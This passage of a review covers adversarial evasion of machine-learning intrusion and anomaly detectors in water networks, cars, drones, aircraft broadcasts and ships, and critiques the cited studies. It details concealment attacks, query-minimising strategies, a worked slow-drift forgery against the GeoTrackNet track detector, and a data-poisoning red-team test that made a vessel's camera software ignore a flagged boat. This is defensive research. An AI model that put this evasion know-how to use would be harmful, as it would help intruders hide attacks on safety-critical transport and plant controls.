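- The false readings must fit both the earlier readings and those the attacker can't change.
- It must reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error, whereas most earlier attacks aimed to change a classifier's label.
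- It must compute each false reading before the next one is due.

Erba and colleagues built a white-box attack and a black-box attack. The white-box attack finds the sensor whose reading the autoencoder reconstructs worst, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that gives the lowest anomaly score. It repeats this until the score falls below the threshold or it runs out of attempts.

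The black-box attacker never needs to query the detector and knows only that it uses deep learning to rebuild readings. The attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it. During the attack, the autoencoder turns each set of abnormal readings into a similar but normal-looking set. The software then rounds on/off values and corrects contradictions, such as a speed reading for a pump that is off.

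The researchers compared both attacks with replay, in which the attacker sends old readings recorded during normal operation. They used two datasets. BATADAL is a simulation of a water network with 43 sensor readings every 15 minutes, a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a physical testbed in Singapore, with 82 readings every second, 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. Without concealment, the detector's recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the recall under each attack:

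| Dataset | Readings the attacker can change | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 40 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| BATADAL | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | Those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
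| WADI | Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings hides an attack almost perfectly when the attacker controls every reading. With only partial control, it can make the attack easier to detect. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 readings raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) compares this to replaying old footage from one security camera when other sensors show that the weather has changed. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings. This is only a rough rule, because replaying four well-chosen WADI readings, or those of one BATADAL controller, did lower recall.

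In the study's best-known result, a white-box attacker who altered readings from four of 82 sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The black-box attack cut it to 0.27. In both cases the researchers chose the four sensors with hindsight, picking those that each attack had changed most often. An intruder who has broken into one controller can alter only that controller's sensors. If this intruder also can't read the rest of the plant's traffic, the black-box attack lowers recall only to 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL. Recall here is measured over moments in time, not whole attacks, so even at a recall of 0.12 a long attack may set off an alarm at some point.

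On a laptop, the black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings for WADI, while the white-box attack averaged 0.6 seconds. Both averages fit within WADI's one-second interval, but only the black-box attack would be fast enough for a system that reports every 10 milliseconds. Intercepting messages also takes time, and *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out that the attacker must keep any added delay too small to notice.

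The researchers also ran a live test on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when either of the two attacks concealed them. However, the attacker could change every reading, and the researchers simulated the interception.

### Later tests on other detectors

The follow-up work suggests that the requirement for physically consistent readings is less of an obstacle than it seems. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors of other designs, and three were vulnerable to forgeries that required no knowledge of the plant. In some cases, reporting each sensor's long-term average as a constant value was enough to reduce recall to zero, although a human looking at the readings could have spotted the forgery.

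An attacker has to stay within a web server's timeout because the server enforces it. A supervisory computer, however, may accept any sensor reading in the right format, so the laws of physics limit what an attacker can forge only to the extent that the detector has learned them. For example, a detector that checks each sensor separately will miss a contradiction between two sensors.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2023), in *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, later reported that an attacker with full knowledge could completely evade a wide range of detectors while altering fewer samples than earlier black-box attacks. However, Erba also combined several detectors into one that withstood every concealment attack in the tests. These follow-ups extend the first study to more detectors, but they share an author with it and rely mainly on data from water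 systems, so they are not independent replications.

### What carries over to cranes, conveyors and engines

None of these experiments used port or ship equipment, but their results may apply there because cranes, conveyors and ship engines use the same kinds of controllers, which often report over protocols that don't authenticate the sender. An intruder between a crane's controller and its monitoring station could replace unauthenticated readings in much the same way.

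Bulk handling is probably the closest match, because hoppers and silos fill and empty much as water tanks do, and the weight leaving one belt should soon appear on the next. An intruder who controls only one belt's readings would face the same problem as the attacker in the partial replays.

Container cranes differ more from water networks. The replay attacks used readings from the same hour on an earlier day, which suits a water network because its readings follow a daily pattern. A crane's readings depend on the wind and on each container's weight and position, so an earlier day's readings would rarely match current conditions. A learned attack would need recordings of many kinds of lift. This variety also makes detection harder, because the detector has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal. Evasion is harder in another way, because the crane driver can see the load without relying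 on the sensors.

On a ship, engine readings are linked to measurements from other systems. If an intruder hides a loss of power by forging the shaft speed, the navigation system will still show the ship slowing down. Ships often separate these networks, which makes it harder for one intruder to forge both readings. But the contradiction reveals the forgery only if someone compares the two. Visky recommends putting a small detector on each network, but this arrangement would miss the contradiction unless the central station also compared readings across networks.

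### Attacking without test runs

Researchers often let the attacker try altered inputs on the detector as many times as needed. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* acknowledges that its black-box attacker, who makes unlimited queries and sees numerical scores, gets more information than a deployed detector usually reveals. Erba and colleagues ruled out queries because any query could set off the alarm the attacker is trying to avoid. Vitorino and colleagues add that a real attacker usually gets no direct answer and only learns that an altered input worked when the whole attack succeeds.

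Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count the queries that get flagged separately from the rest. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as bad, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of being caught. In their tests on image classifiers, at least half the queries in every existing attack were flagged. The most economical attack, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. Against an intrusion detector, that would mean 244 alarms before the real attack began.

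An attacker can set off fewer alarms by sending more queries that the detector doesn't flag. If the detector's boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 evenly spaced steps between a benign record and a malicious one, repeatedly halving the range finds it in about ten queries, of which around five set off an alarm. Starting at the benign end and moving one step at a time may take hundreds of queries but sets off only one alarm. Debenedetti and colleagues used methods based on this idea to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For one type of attack, the version with the fewest flagged queries needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones.

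Attacks designed to limit flagged queries can still expose the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) says these attacks can require millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. An online image service might not notice millions of harmless uploads, but even benign-looking test records could stand out on a ship's repetitive control network.

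An attacker could buy the same detection product and practise evading it in private. This works best against a classifier that the vendor sells already trained, because an anomaly detector trained on one ship's traffic learns a decision boundary that the attacker's copy would not have.

How much an alarm harms the attacker depends on who responds to it. Debenedetti and colleagues considered online services that suspend accounts automatically. On a ship where nobody has time to investigate alarms, an intruder could spread a few dozen test queries over several weeks with little risk.

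## How well have detectors in vehicles, drones and aircraft held up in tests?

Several groups have tested evasion on data from cars and drones, which is closer to real transport than data from office networks or water plants. Two detailed tests use CAN bus recordings from real cars.

### How the car tests worked

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked six anomaly detectors that read the data bytes of CAN messages. Two are autoencoders. The smaller checks one message at a time, and the larger, CANdito, rebuilds 40 messages together. The other four make predictions from the previous 39 messages.

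They used two public datasets. ReCAN contains over two hours of city and highway driving in an Alfa Romeo Giulia, to which the researchers added five kinds of synthetic attack:

| Attack added to ReCAN | What the attacker does | Recall before any evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Sends random values | 84–98% |
| Continuous change | Moves one signal gradually to a random value | 43–78% |
| Change to minimum | Moves one signal gradually to zero | 51–78% |
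| Injection replay | Slips old messages in among the real ones | 0–69% |
| Masquerade replay | Silences the real sender and sends old messages in its place | 0–36% |

In the other dataset, CarHacking, experimenters injected false engine speeds and gear positions into a running car through its diagnostic port. They kept these attacks simple for safety, and all six detectors caught every one.

Besides a white-box attacker, the study includes a grey-box attacker, who has the detector's training data but not the model, and a black-box attacker, who has neither. Both must develop their attacks on a surrogate model. To simulate the black-box case, the researchers split each dataset in two and trained the surrogate on one half and the detector on the other. Both halves come from the same car, which favours the attacker.

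The attacks used two versions of the step-by-step gradient method and a third method called DeepFool. DeepFool treats the detector's boundary as if it were flat near the current record and jumps just past it:

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ − (1 + η) · (s(xᵗ) − τ) · ∇s / ‖∇s‖²

Here s is the anomaly score, τ the alarm threshold, ∇s the gradient of the score and η a small extra push. On the invented three-feature detector used earlier, which has a score of 0.9 and weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the formula lowers the features by about 0.62, 0.47 and 0.31, bringing the score to the threshold in one step. It changes the most heavily weighted feature most, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every feature by the same amount. After each step, the software rounded the values to whole numbers that fit in a CAN message. It changed only the attacker's own messages.

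Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five classifiers on ROAD, a dataset of about 3.5 hours of traffic from a real vehicle on a test stand. The classifiers were a decision tree, a random forest, extra trees (a variant of the random forest that splits the data more randomly), XGBoost and a small neural network. Each model labels one message at a time from its eight data bytes, without the identifier or the timing. The attacker could change each byte, a value from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or at most 5. They computed all the changes on a neural network and reused them against the tree-based models, so those models faced only a transferred attack.

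### How far detection fell

Longari and colleagues report that recall on the ReCAN dataset fell by up to 60 percentage points in the white-box case, 39 in the grey-box case and 43 in the black-box case. These are the worst results among hundreds of combinations, and each comes from fairly unusual circumstances.

DeepFool caused the 60-point drop by disguising fuzzing attacks from a predictor, whose recall fell from 84% to 24%. On average, the most heavily altered signal in each message moved by about three-quarters of its full range, so little of the original message was left. The 39-point drop, from 69% to 30%, was for injection replay, with a surrogate closely related to the target. This result is more worrying because the changes averaged only 8% of a signal's range. The 43-point drop was against the small autoencoder, using a surrogate of the same design. With a surrogate of a different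 design, the same attack mostly caused drops of about 20 points or less.

Averages over both datasets and all three methods give a better picture of the typical result. The unaltered column is a simple average of the recall for the seven attacks:

| Detector | Unaltered | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small autoencoder | 55% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| CANdito | 76% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
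| Four predictors | 69–71% | 45–49% | 62–64% | 62–64% |

An attacker who chose the best method for each case would do more damage than these figures show. DeepFool alone cut recall by an average of 31 points in the white-box case and about 10 points in each of the other cases.

CANdito was the hardest to evade, and Longari and colleagues conclude that autoencoders resist evasion better than predictors. Their results support this for CANdito but not for the small autoencoder, which started with lower recall and lost about as much of it as the predictors did in the white-box case. The difference may lie in how the detectors use earlier messages. A predictor relies heavily on the latest messages, so an attacker can often avoid detection by staying close to the last value sent. A forged message that gets through also becomes part of the history the predictor uses for its next forecast. CANdito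 gives recent messages less weight and processes the traffic in separate blocks.

The CarHacking results were much more extreme. The two gradient methods had no effect, but DeepFool cut recall from 100% to about 15% in some tests, including black-box ones. Its changes were so small that their average rounds to zero. This suggests that the spoofed messages lay very close to the alarm threshold, even where recall had been perfect. Longari and colleagues write that no surrogate evaded CANdito on this dataset, but their table shows CANdito's recall falling to 14% in one grey-box test of gear spoofing.

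Some altered attacks became easier to detect. A replayed message is an exact copy of normal traffic, so the small autoencoder can't detect it, but altering the message can make it look unusual. In one black-box test, this raised recall from zero to 7%. The paper also lists rises of up to 17 points for the change-to-minimum attack, but many of these came with alterations that round to zero. Alterations that small are unlikely to have had so large an effect, and a mismatch between the altered and unaltered test sets is a more likely cause.

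Hossain and Moriano's results vary even more from one attack to another. This table gives the share of attack messages that each model missed, before and after the strongest alteration (projected gradient descent with changes of up to 5 per byte):

| Attack | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0% → 31% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51% | 2% → 4% |
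| False maximum speed | 3% → 45% | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 3% → 50% | 25% → 21% |
| Reverse light on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |
| Reverse light off | 43% → 95% | 44% → 99.7% | 43% → 99.7% | 43% → 99% | 63% → 86% |

The altered tests don't always cover the same messages as the unaltered ones, which is probably why the neural network seems to improve on the speed attack.

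Hossain and Moriano recommend extra trees as the best trade-off and describe the neural network as fully compromised in some cases. Extra trees did well against fuzzing and the false-speed attack. But in the reverse-light attacks, the neural network missed fewer altered messages than any tree-based model, even though the researchers had designed the alterations against a neural network. Extra trees missed nearly everything in the reverse-light-off attack, an exception to the researchers' statement that the model generally kept missed attacks below 60%.

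The claim that the neural network failed completely rests on six altered messages from an attack that reports a false maximum engine temperature. The network missed all six, but it had also missed all 88 unaltered messages of that attack, so the result does not show that the alteration helped. XGBoost also missed all six in one test. For another attack, which falsifies several related signals, no altered message passed the validity checks, so the share that the detectors would have missed is unknown rather than zero.

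In the reverse-light-on results, the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version left the decision tree's missed messages at 273, the same as with no alteration, but projected gradient descent raised the number to 14,433. Hossain and Moriano describe this method as differing from the multi-step version mainly by starting from a random point. A neural network that is very sure of its answer can have a gradient of practically zero, in which case the other two methods would hardly change the message. If that happened here, the random start may have caused much of the increase by itself. A test with purely random changes would show whether it did, but the study doesn't include one.

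The researchers also altered benign messages to see whether an attacker could cause false alarms. This was much harder, and no model flagged more than 2% of the altered messages.

### Would the altered messages still do harm?

Longari and colleagues plotted the original signal, the attack and the altered attack together to check whether attacks kept their effect. In some of the plots, the altered signal still follows the attack and every message evades the detector. In others, the alteration pulls the signal back almost to the value that the silenced sender would have transmitted, so the detector raises no alarm but the attack no longer has any effect. The continuous-change attack falsifies one signal and leaves the rest of the message normal. It repeatedly lost its effect in this way, because the easiest way to make such a message look consistent is to remove the false value.

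Some of the evasions that lowered recall must have been harmless, but their share is unknown because the plots are only examples and Longari and colleagues don't count how often each outcome occurred. They had no test vehicle, so they couldn't measure how a car would have responded.

CAN messages also arrive too quickly for an attacker to compute each alteration on the spot, which can take up to 50 steps. Longari and colleagues tried preparing attacks in advance. They took sequences in which every message had evaded a predictor, then searched the recorded ReCAN traffic for other moments when the same sequence might work. They counted a moment as suitable if at least the ten messages before it matched those before the original attack.

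Preparing attack sequences in advance worked well for two of the 12 message identifiers tested. Their signals change slowly and keep returning to the same values, so one prepared sequence had nearly 1,800 possible insertion points. Insertions at points with long matching histories succeeded 95% of the time. At those points, an average of 38 preceding messages matched exactly, and a predictor reads only 39, so the traffic had to repeat almost exactly. Such insertion points were rare for the other ten identifiers. Longari and colleagues conclude that advance preparation is often possible, but their results show this for only two identifiers. They don't know what those two control, because the manufacturer keeps the meaning of the messages secret. They left CANdito out of this test because too few complete sequences had evaded it.

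Hossain and Moriano kept each message's identifier and length unchanged and its bytes within the valid range, so the altered messages would be legal on a CAN bus. They state that they don't claim the messages keep their physical meaning. Changing a false speed by a few units still leaves it false, but a byte can also hold several on/off settings, and adding 5 to it may change the one the attacker needs. The 95% figure for the reverse light is therefore an upper limit on useful evasion, which could be far lower.

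### Drones

In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers at Florida State University. The data came from a small DJI Tello drone that flew set routes while one computer logged its sensor readings and another recorded its wireless traffic. In the malicious flights, an attacker falsified the drone's position estimates to divert it from its route. Each record combines 31 physical features, such as position and velocity, with 34 network features, such as message length and signal quality.

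For some attacks, the researchers trained surrogates on a separate public dataset from a similar setup with the same type of drone, which is a stricter test than splitting one recording in two. They made adversarial examples on these surrogates with fast gradient methods and the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong label. The other attacks queried the target directly. The boundary attack starts from a record that the detector already accepts and moves it towards the one the attacker wants accepted, making only changes that the detector still accepts. The ZOO attack estimates the gradient from the detector's scores.

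| Detector | Recall, unaltered attack | Fast gradient | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Support vector machine | 96% | 68% | 36% | 41% | 36% |
| Basic neural network | 99% | 77% | 81% | 90% | 48% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| LSTM (reads records in sequence) | 99.6% | 69% | 35% | 39% | 32% |

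The results only partly support Aboelmagd and colleagues' conclusions that simpler models are more fragile and that attacks using queries do more damage. Their random forest had only five trees, each at most two decisions deep, so its collapse is weak evidence about the much larger forests that operators would normally use. The support vector machine, their other simple model, did slightly better than the LSTM against three of the four kinds of attack. Among the query attacks, ZOO was consistently strong, but the boundary attack hurt the basic neural network less than either surrogate method did. Outsiders rarely see the scores that ZOO needs, and the paper doesn't report how many queries ZOO used.

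The larger doubt is whether the altered records would still divert a drone. The paper's formulas alter benign records, whereas an intruder would have to alter attack records without disabling the attack. False alarm rates also changed sharply between tests (the convolutional network wrongly flagged 10% of benign records in the ordinary test and 40% in the Carlini–Wagner test), which suggests that the researchers altered benign records too, as Ennaji and colleagues seem to have done. The paper also does not explain how examples made for the public dataset, which has 53 features, were fitted to the target's dataset, which has 65. The study shows that these classifiers are easily confused, but it does not show that an attacker could divert a drone unnoticed.

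### Aircraft position broadcasts

Researchers have built detectors that use either the radio signal or the message content to find forged ADS-B broadcasts. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) uses the radio signal. One neural network classifies each message as coming from a real aircraft or from a software-defined radio, the cheap programmable transmitter that a forger on the ground would probably use. If the message passes, another network identifies the aircraft from small irregularities in its signal and checks this against the identity in the message.

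The first network caught 99.34% of forged messages and wrongly flagged 0.43% of real ones. The second picked the correct aircraft out of 238 in 96.66% of cases. However, the researchers recorded the real messages outdoors and the forged ones over a cable or in a shielded basement room, so the first network may have learned differences between the recording conditions as well as between the transmitters.

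It was also weak on forgeries missing from its training data. When Ying and colleagues trained it only on invented aircraft, it caught 22% of messages that a forger had copied and retransmitted, and 0.3% of replays of the original radio waveform. An attacker could get past that version by using a different kind of forgery, without needing an adversarial example.

Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, tested detectors that check the position, altitude, speed and heading reported over a series of messages. They added slow drifts to real flight data, for instance raising the reported altitude by 82 feet with every message. Their best detector, a neural network for sequences called xLSTM, reached an F1 score of 98.9%. It scored 91.0% on an attack it had not trained on, which makes the aircraft appear fixed in place with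 a speed of zero. It takes 7.26 seconds to classify the messages, which is within the 5 to 12 seconds between updates of a rotating radar but slow for crowded airspace. A transformer, the design behind most language models, took 2.1 seconds but scored lower, with 94.3% on the attacks it had trained on and 83.2% on the new one.

The 2019 and 2025 results can't be ranked because they measure different things on different attacks, but they suggest the two kinds of detector could work together. A forger who broadcasts a track that a real aircraft could fly might get past a detector that checks only the content, but would still have to imitate an aircraft's transmitter to get past the other kind.

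Neither study tested evasion. Ying and colleagues shifted the forged signal's radio frequency to imitate a moving aircraft, but they did not tune the signal to fool the network. Ngamboé and colleagues used drifts of a fixed size. Their data has one update every 10 seconds and their detector reads 50 messages at a time, so the altitude error grows to about 4,100 feet over some eight minutes. An attacker who knew about the detector could try a slower or less regular drift.

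Shang, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied evasion of detectors of forged broadcasts in *Adversarial Examples on Deep-Learning-Based ADS-B Spoofing Detection*. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied evasion of anomaly detectors in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, and adapted the fast gradient sign method to account for the links between successive messages. The high scores from 2019 and 2025 measure how well the detectors catch forgers who aren't trying to evade them.

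### Model type, data and attacker knowledge

The tests don't show that any type of model is safe. A random forest did worst in the drone study, but extra trees, a similar model, beat the neural network on two of the four car attacks in the table above. Among detectors that read messages in sequence, CANdito held up well, but the LSTM in the drone study lost two-thirds of its recall. The details of a detector's design seem to matter more than its model type, so an operator would have to test the particular detector it plans to install.

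The results are more consistent on data: in both CarHacking and the drone flights, detectors that scored almost perfectly on simple recordings could still fail badly. Hossain and Moriano shuffled all their messages before dividing them into training and test sets, so near-identical neighbours from one recording could land in both. This tends to inflate scores on unaltered traffic and makes the later fall look steeper. None of these tests used railway data, and two car datasets differ too much for the figures to be applied to trains or signalling.

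Longari and colleagues found that having the exact model helped an attacker far more than having its training data, which gave almost no advantage over separate recordings from the same car. Keeping the model secret therefore helps, but it isn't enough on its own. Black-box attacks still produced some of the largest drops in both the CarHacking and the drone tests, and the tree-based models in Hossain and Moriano's study failed against examples made for a different model. An attacker who tailored the changes to those trees might do even better. Most of these detectors had no training against evasion, and such training can make a considerable difference. Longari and colleagues cite an earlier attack on in-vehicle Ethernet that cut recall to 2% before retraining restored it to about 98%.

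## What has been tested at sea and in ports?

Researchers have tried to hide attacks in recordings from real cars and a real drone. Non-exhaustive literature searches found no comparable evasion test on the network of a real ship or port. Existing maritime studies cover ordinary detection on network traffic, false or unusual ship positions, and attacks on software that recognises other vessels.

### Network traffic on ships

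Lu and colleagues tested their smart-ship classifier only on NSL-KDD. Tavallaee and colleagues made this dataset from the KDD Cup 1999 dataset by removing redundant records and setting a standard split between training and test data. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and DARPA, the US defence research agency, had released the earlier dataset from recordings of a simulated computer network. The attacks in NSL-KDD include port scans, floods, password guessing and buffer overflows that give a user full control of a machine. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, NSL-KDD doesn't represent shipboard protocols such as NMEA 2000 and Modbus, and it contains no false AIS or GPS positions.

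Scores on NSL-KDD can help someone choose a design by showing which model performs better on the same records. Lu and colleagues combined two kinds of neural network, and the combination separated attacks from normal traffic with 98.96% accuracy, compared with 95.63% and 96.45% for the two networks alone.

The score is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle new attacks, even on an office network. The standard test set includes 17 kinds of attack that are missing from the training set, but Lu and colleagues merged the two sets when they tuned the model, so examples of those attacks could have ended up in the training data. They also tried 180 combinations of settings, and the best one's accuracy, 99.03%, is identical to the final result they report for sorting traffic into five classes. If they used the same test records to choose the settings and to measure the final accuracy, the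 result is somewhat inflated.

An attack on a ship may look nothing like those in the NSL-KDD dataset. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) describes malware that sits on a ship's navigation network, reads the unencrypted traffic and injects messages with false compass readings, AIS data or radar echoes. NSL-KDD has no examples of well-formed but false heading messages from which a detector could learn to recognise them.

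A high score also does not show that a detector resists evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, lists white-box tests that used the fast gradient sign method and related attacks against neural networks trained on NSL-KDD. Lu and colleagues leave the question of resistance to evasion to future work.

They also write that no dedicated open dataset for maritime intrusion detection exists, but there is at least one. Wolsing, Saillard and colleagues released the RadarPWN dataset in 2022 with their paper *Network Attacks Against Marine Radar Systems*. They examined eight families of radar protocol from three manufacturers and found that all eight send the radar picture to the bridge without protection. They then simulated a ship using one of these protocols and attacked the picture, for example by blurring or rotating it, or by adding, removing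 or moving individual echoes. They argue that a gradually moved echo is harder to detect than an added or removed one, because a lookout can see whether a ship is there but may not notice that it's slightly out of place. The data is simulated, but researchers could use it for an evasion test on maritime traffic.

### Port control systems

There is even less evidence from ports. *Cyber intrusion detection in operations of bulk handling ports* (2018) describes a simulation of the control systems at a port that receives, stockpiles and loads bulk material. The researchers tried several well-known machine-learning methods on it, and these did well on accuracy and false alarms. But after comparing the simulation with a working environment, they concluded that the simulation needed further analysis and modelling before anyone could apply it to real ports. The study did not examine evasion.

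### Altered ship tracks

Researchers have done more with AIS data, which is plentiful and public. *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (Rowe, Lipow and colleagues, 2024) studies software that infers a ship's type from its size and movements. Such software can help expose smugglers or illegal fishing boats that hide or misreport what they are, but it does not detect network intrusions.

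The team, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, took a week of records from US coastal waters in December 2021 and reduced about 44.6 million reports to 15,590 tracks. They summarised each track with features such as average speed, ship length, the ratio of width to length and average distance from the nearest port. They then altered eight numerical features, one or two at a time, using

X′ = X + k(X − M) or X′ = X + k(X − m)

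where M and m are the highest and lowest values of the feature. After a first round with random values of k, they moved it from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For example, if a ship's width is 0.2 of its length and the highest ratio in the data is 0.5, the first formula with k = −0.5 gives 0.35, which is halfway to the maximum. At k = −1, every ship gets the same value and the feature no longer helps to tell them apart.

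The random forest was the most robust of the nine kinds of model, with accuracy falling only from 100% to 99.7%. Decision tables were fairly robust overall but lost nearly 90% of their accuracy in extreme cases when the distance to port changed. Some changes made a model more accurate. Rowe and colleagues concluded that they had found no major vulnerabilities.

This result is weak evidence that the models resist evasion. The altered tracks came from the models' training data, which a random forest can nearly memorise. The starting accuracy of 100% probably reflects memorisation, since accuracy elsewhere in the paper is 83.1% for identifying ship types, or 93.9% with cargo ships and tankers combined. The changes also followed a fixed grid, whereas an attacker would search for the combination most likely to fool the model. However, an attacker would have to falsify many of a real ship's reports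 consistently to shift an average, and Rowe and colleagues note that large changes would be obvious to anyone inspecting the data.

### How a detector scores a voyage

Other software looks for unusual voyages. In *GeoTrackNet*, Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) trained an anomaly detector on data from ships passing Ushant, off the western tip of France, to find signs of accidents and illegal activity. They excluded methods that examine the AIS signal itself.

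GeoTrackNet reduces a voyage to one point every ten minutes and rounds position to about 1 km, speed to 1 knot and course to 5°. A neural network then estimates how probable each point is from the earlier ones. The detector marks a point as unlikely if its probability falls in the lowest 10% of those for other ships' reports in the same small area. The comparison is local because the network predicts ships' movements well in busy shipping lanes but badly in quiet waters. With one threshold for the whole region, nearly all the alarms came from places where its predictions were poor.

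One unlikely point means little, so the detector looks for stretches of track that contain too many. For a stretch of n points with at least u unlikely ones, it calculates

F = [T(T + 1)/2] × Σ C(n, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = u to n

Here T is the number of points in the whole track, and T(T + 1)/2 is the number of stretches it contains. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. F estimates how many stretches like this would turn up by chance, and a low value raises the alarm. A four-hour track of 24 points has 300 possible stretches, which gives these results for a stretch of six points:

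| Unlikely points out of six | Chance for one stretch | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.0055% | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0003 |

If the alarm threshold were 0.1, five unlikely points would set it off and four would not.

A forger can exploit this with the slow drift described earlier. Suppose a ship is making 12 knots, covering two nautical miles between points, and the forged reports push it sideways by an extra 0.1 mile each time. The reported course changes by less than 3° and the speed by about 0.02 knots. The position shifts by the width of one bin in about an hour, and after two hours the ship appears 1.2 miles from its true position. Few of these points need to look unlikely until the false track enters water that ships rarely use. Smaller bins would not simply fix this, because the network would then have to predict positions more precisely. When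 Nguyen and colleagues made the bins five times finer, the detector's results changed, and they concluded that the model had too much to learn.

The length of the tracks given to the detector also matters. One cargo ship in the data left port and then returned to it. Every part of the voyage looked normal, so the detector missed it when tracks were limited to eight hours, but caught it when the limit was 16 or 24 hours.

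In the main test, on cargo ships and tankers, GeoTrackNet flagged 25 tracks, and AIS experts judged only one to be a false alarm. Its recall is unknown because nobody had a list of all the real anomalies in the data.

Newer studies avoid this problem by generating anomalies. *AIS-LLM* (2025) tests its detector on shifted routes, abnormal headings and abnormal speeds. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) includes a slower kind that builds up over the first two-thirds of a period, before the ship returns smoothly to its route in the last third. That is closer to what a patient forger might do. But an equation determines the deviation, whereas an evasion attack would adjust it to get past a particular detector.

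### False satellite positions

Slow changes are also harder to catch in signals from satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS. Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025), in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, simulated aircraft landings under two kinds of attack. A targeted attack moves one aircraft's apparent position smoothly away from its true path, by 300 to 1,000 metres. A regional attack sends the same false signals to every receiver in an area, which causes a sudden jump in apparent position when the attack starts and ends.

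The detector calculates how quickly the rate of change in the measured distance to each satellite is changing, which reveals false accelerations. A jump shows up clearly, but a steady drift does not show up once it is under way. A targeted attacker still has to estimate the victim's position and the signal noise, and errors in those estimates can reveal the attack.

The best model misclassified 0.16% of all moments in the test. Its error rate was 0.31% for targeted attacks and 0.03% for regional ones. (One sentence in the paper says that regional attacks should be harder to detect, but the results for all four models show the opposite.) About 22% of the test signal was false, and the model failed to detect the false signal in 0.11% of all moments, so its recall was roughly 99.5%. These excellent figures come from tests with simulated aircraft and simulated attackers who did not try to evade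 the detector. Results could differ for ships, which move more slowly and receive signals reflected off the sea.

### Software that recognises other vessels

The most realistic adversarial tests at sea involve software that recognises objects in camera, radar and AIS displays. This software detects ships rather than network attacks, so the test results can't be read as detection rates for intrusions.

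In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) set out a five-step procedure for red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The testers agree the scope, gather information and model the threats, attack the system, report the weaknesses with possible remedies, and retest after repairs. The researchers tried this on the camera software of Bauza, an uncrewed vessel at the University of Plymouth. When the link to shore fails, the software lets the vessel continue if the way looks clear and makes it stop and wait if it detects an object. The software had no defences against adversarial attack.

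Walter and colleagues got their most striking result from poisoning rather than evasion. They altered the training data so that the software would not recognise a vessel displaying a multicoloured flag. For safety, they ran the software on a much smaller boat, which crashed into the vessel when the flag was visible. Bright patches worked from further away than camouflage patterns, and salt on the camera housing and the angle of the sun also affected the attack. An evasion attack restricted to 50 pixels had limited success.

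The same team then compared defences directly in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025), using camera, radar and AIS recordings that Bauza collected off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Their sensor-fusion system checks whether an object appears in more than one source, whether the positions match and whether the reported size fits the radar echo. It raises its confidence in the object after each successful check and lowers it after each failed one.

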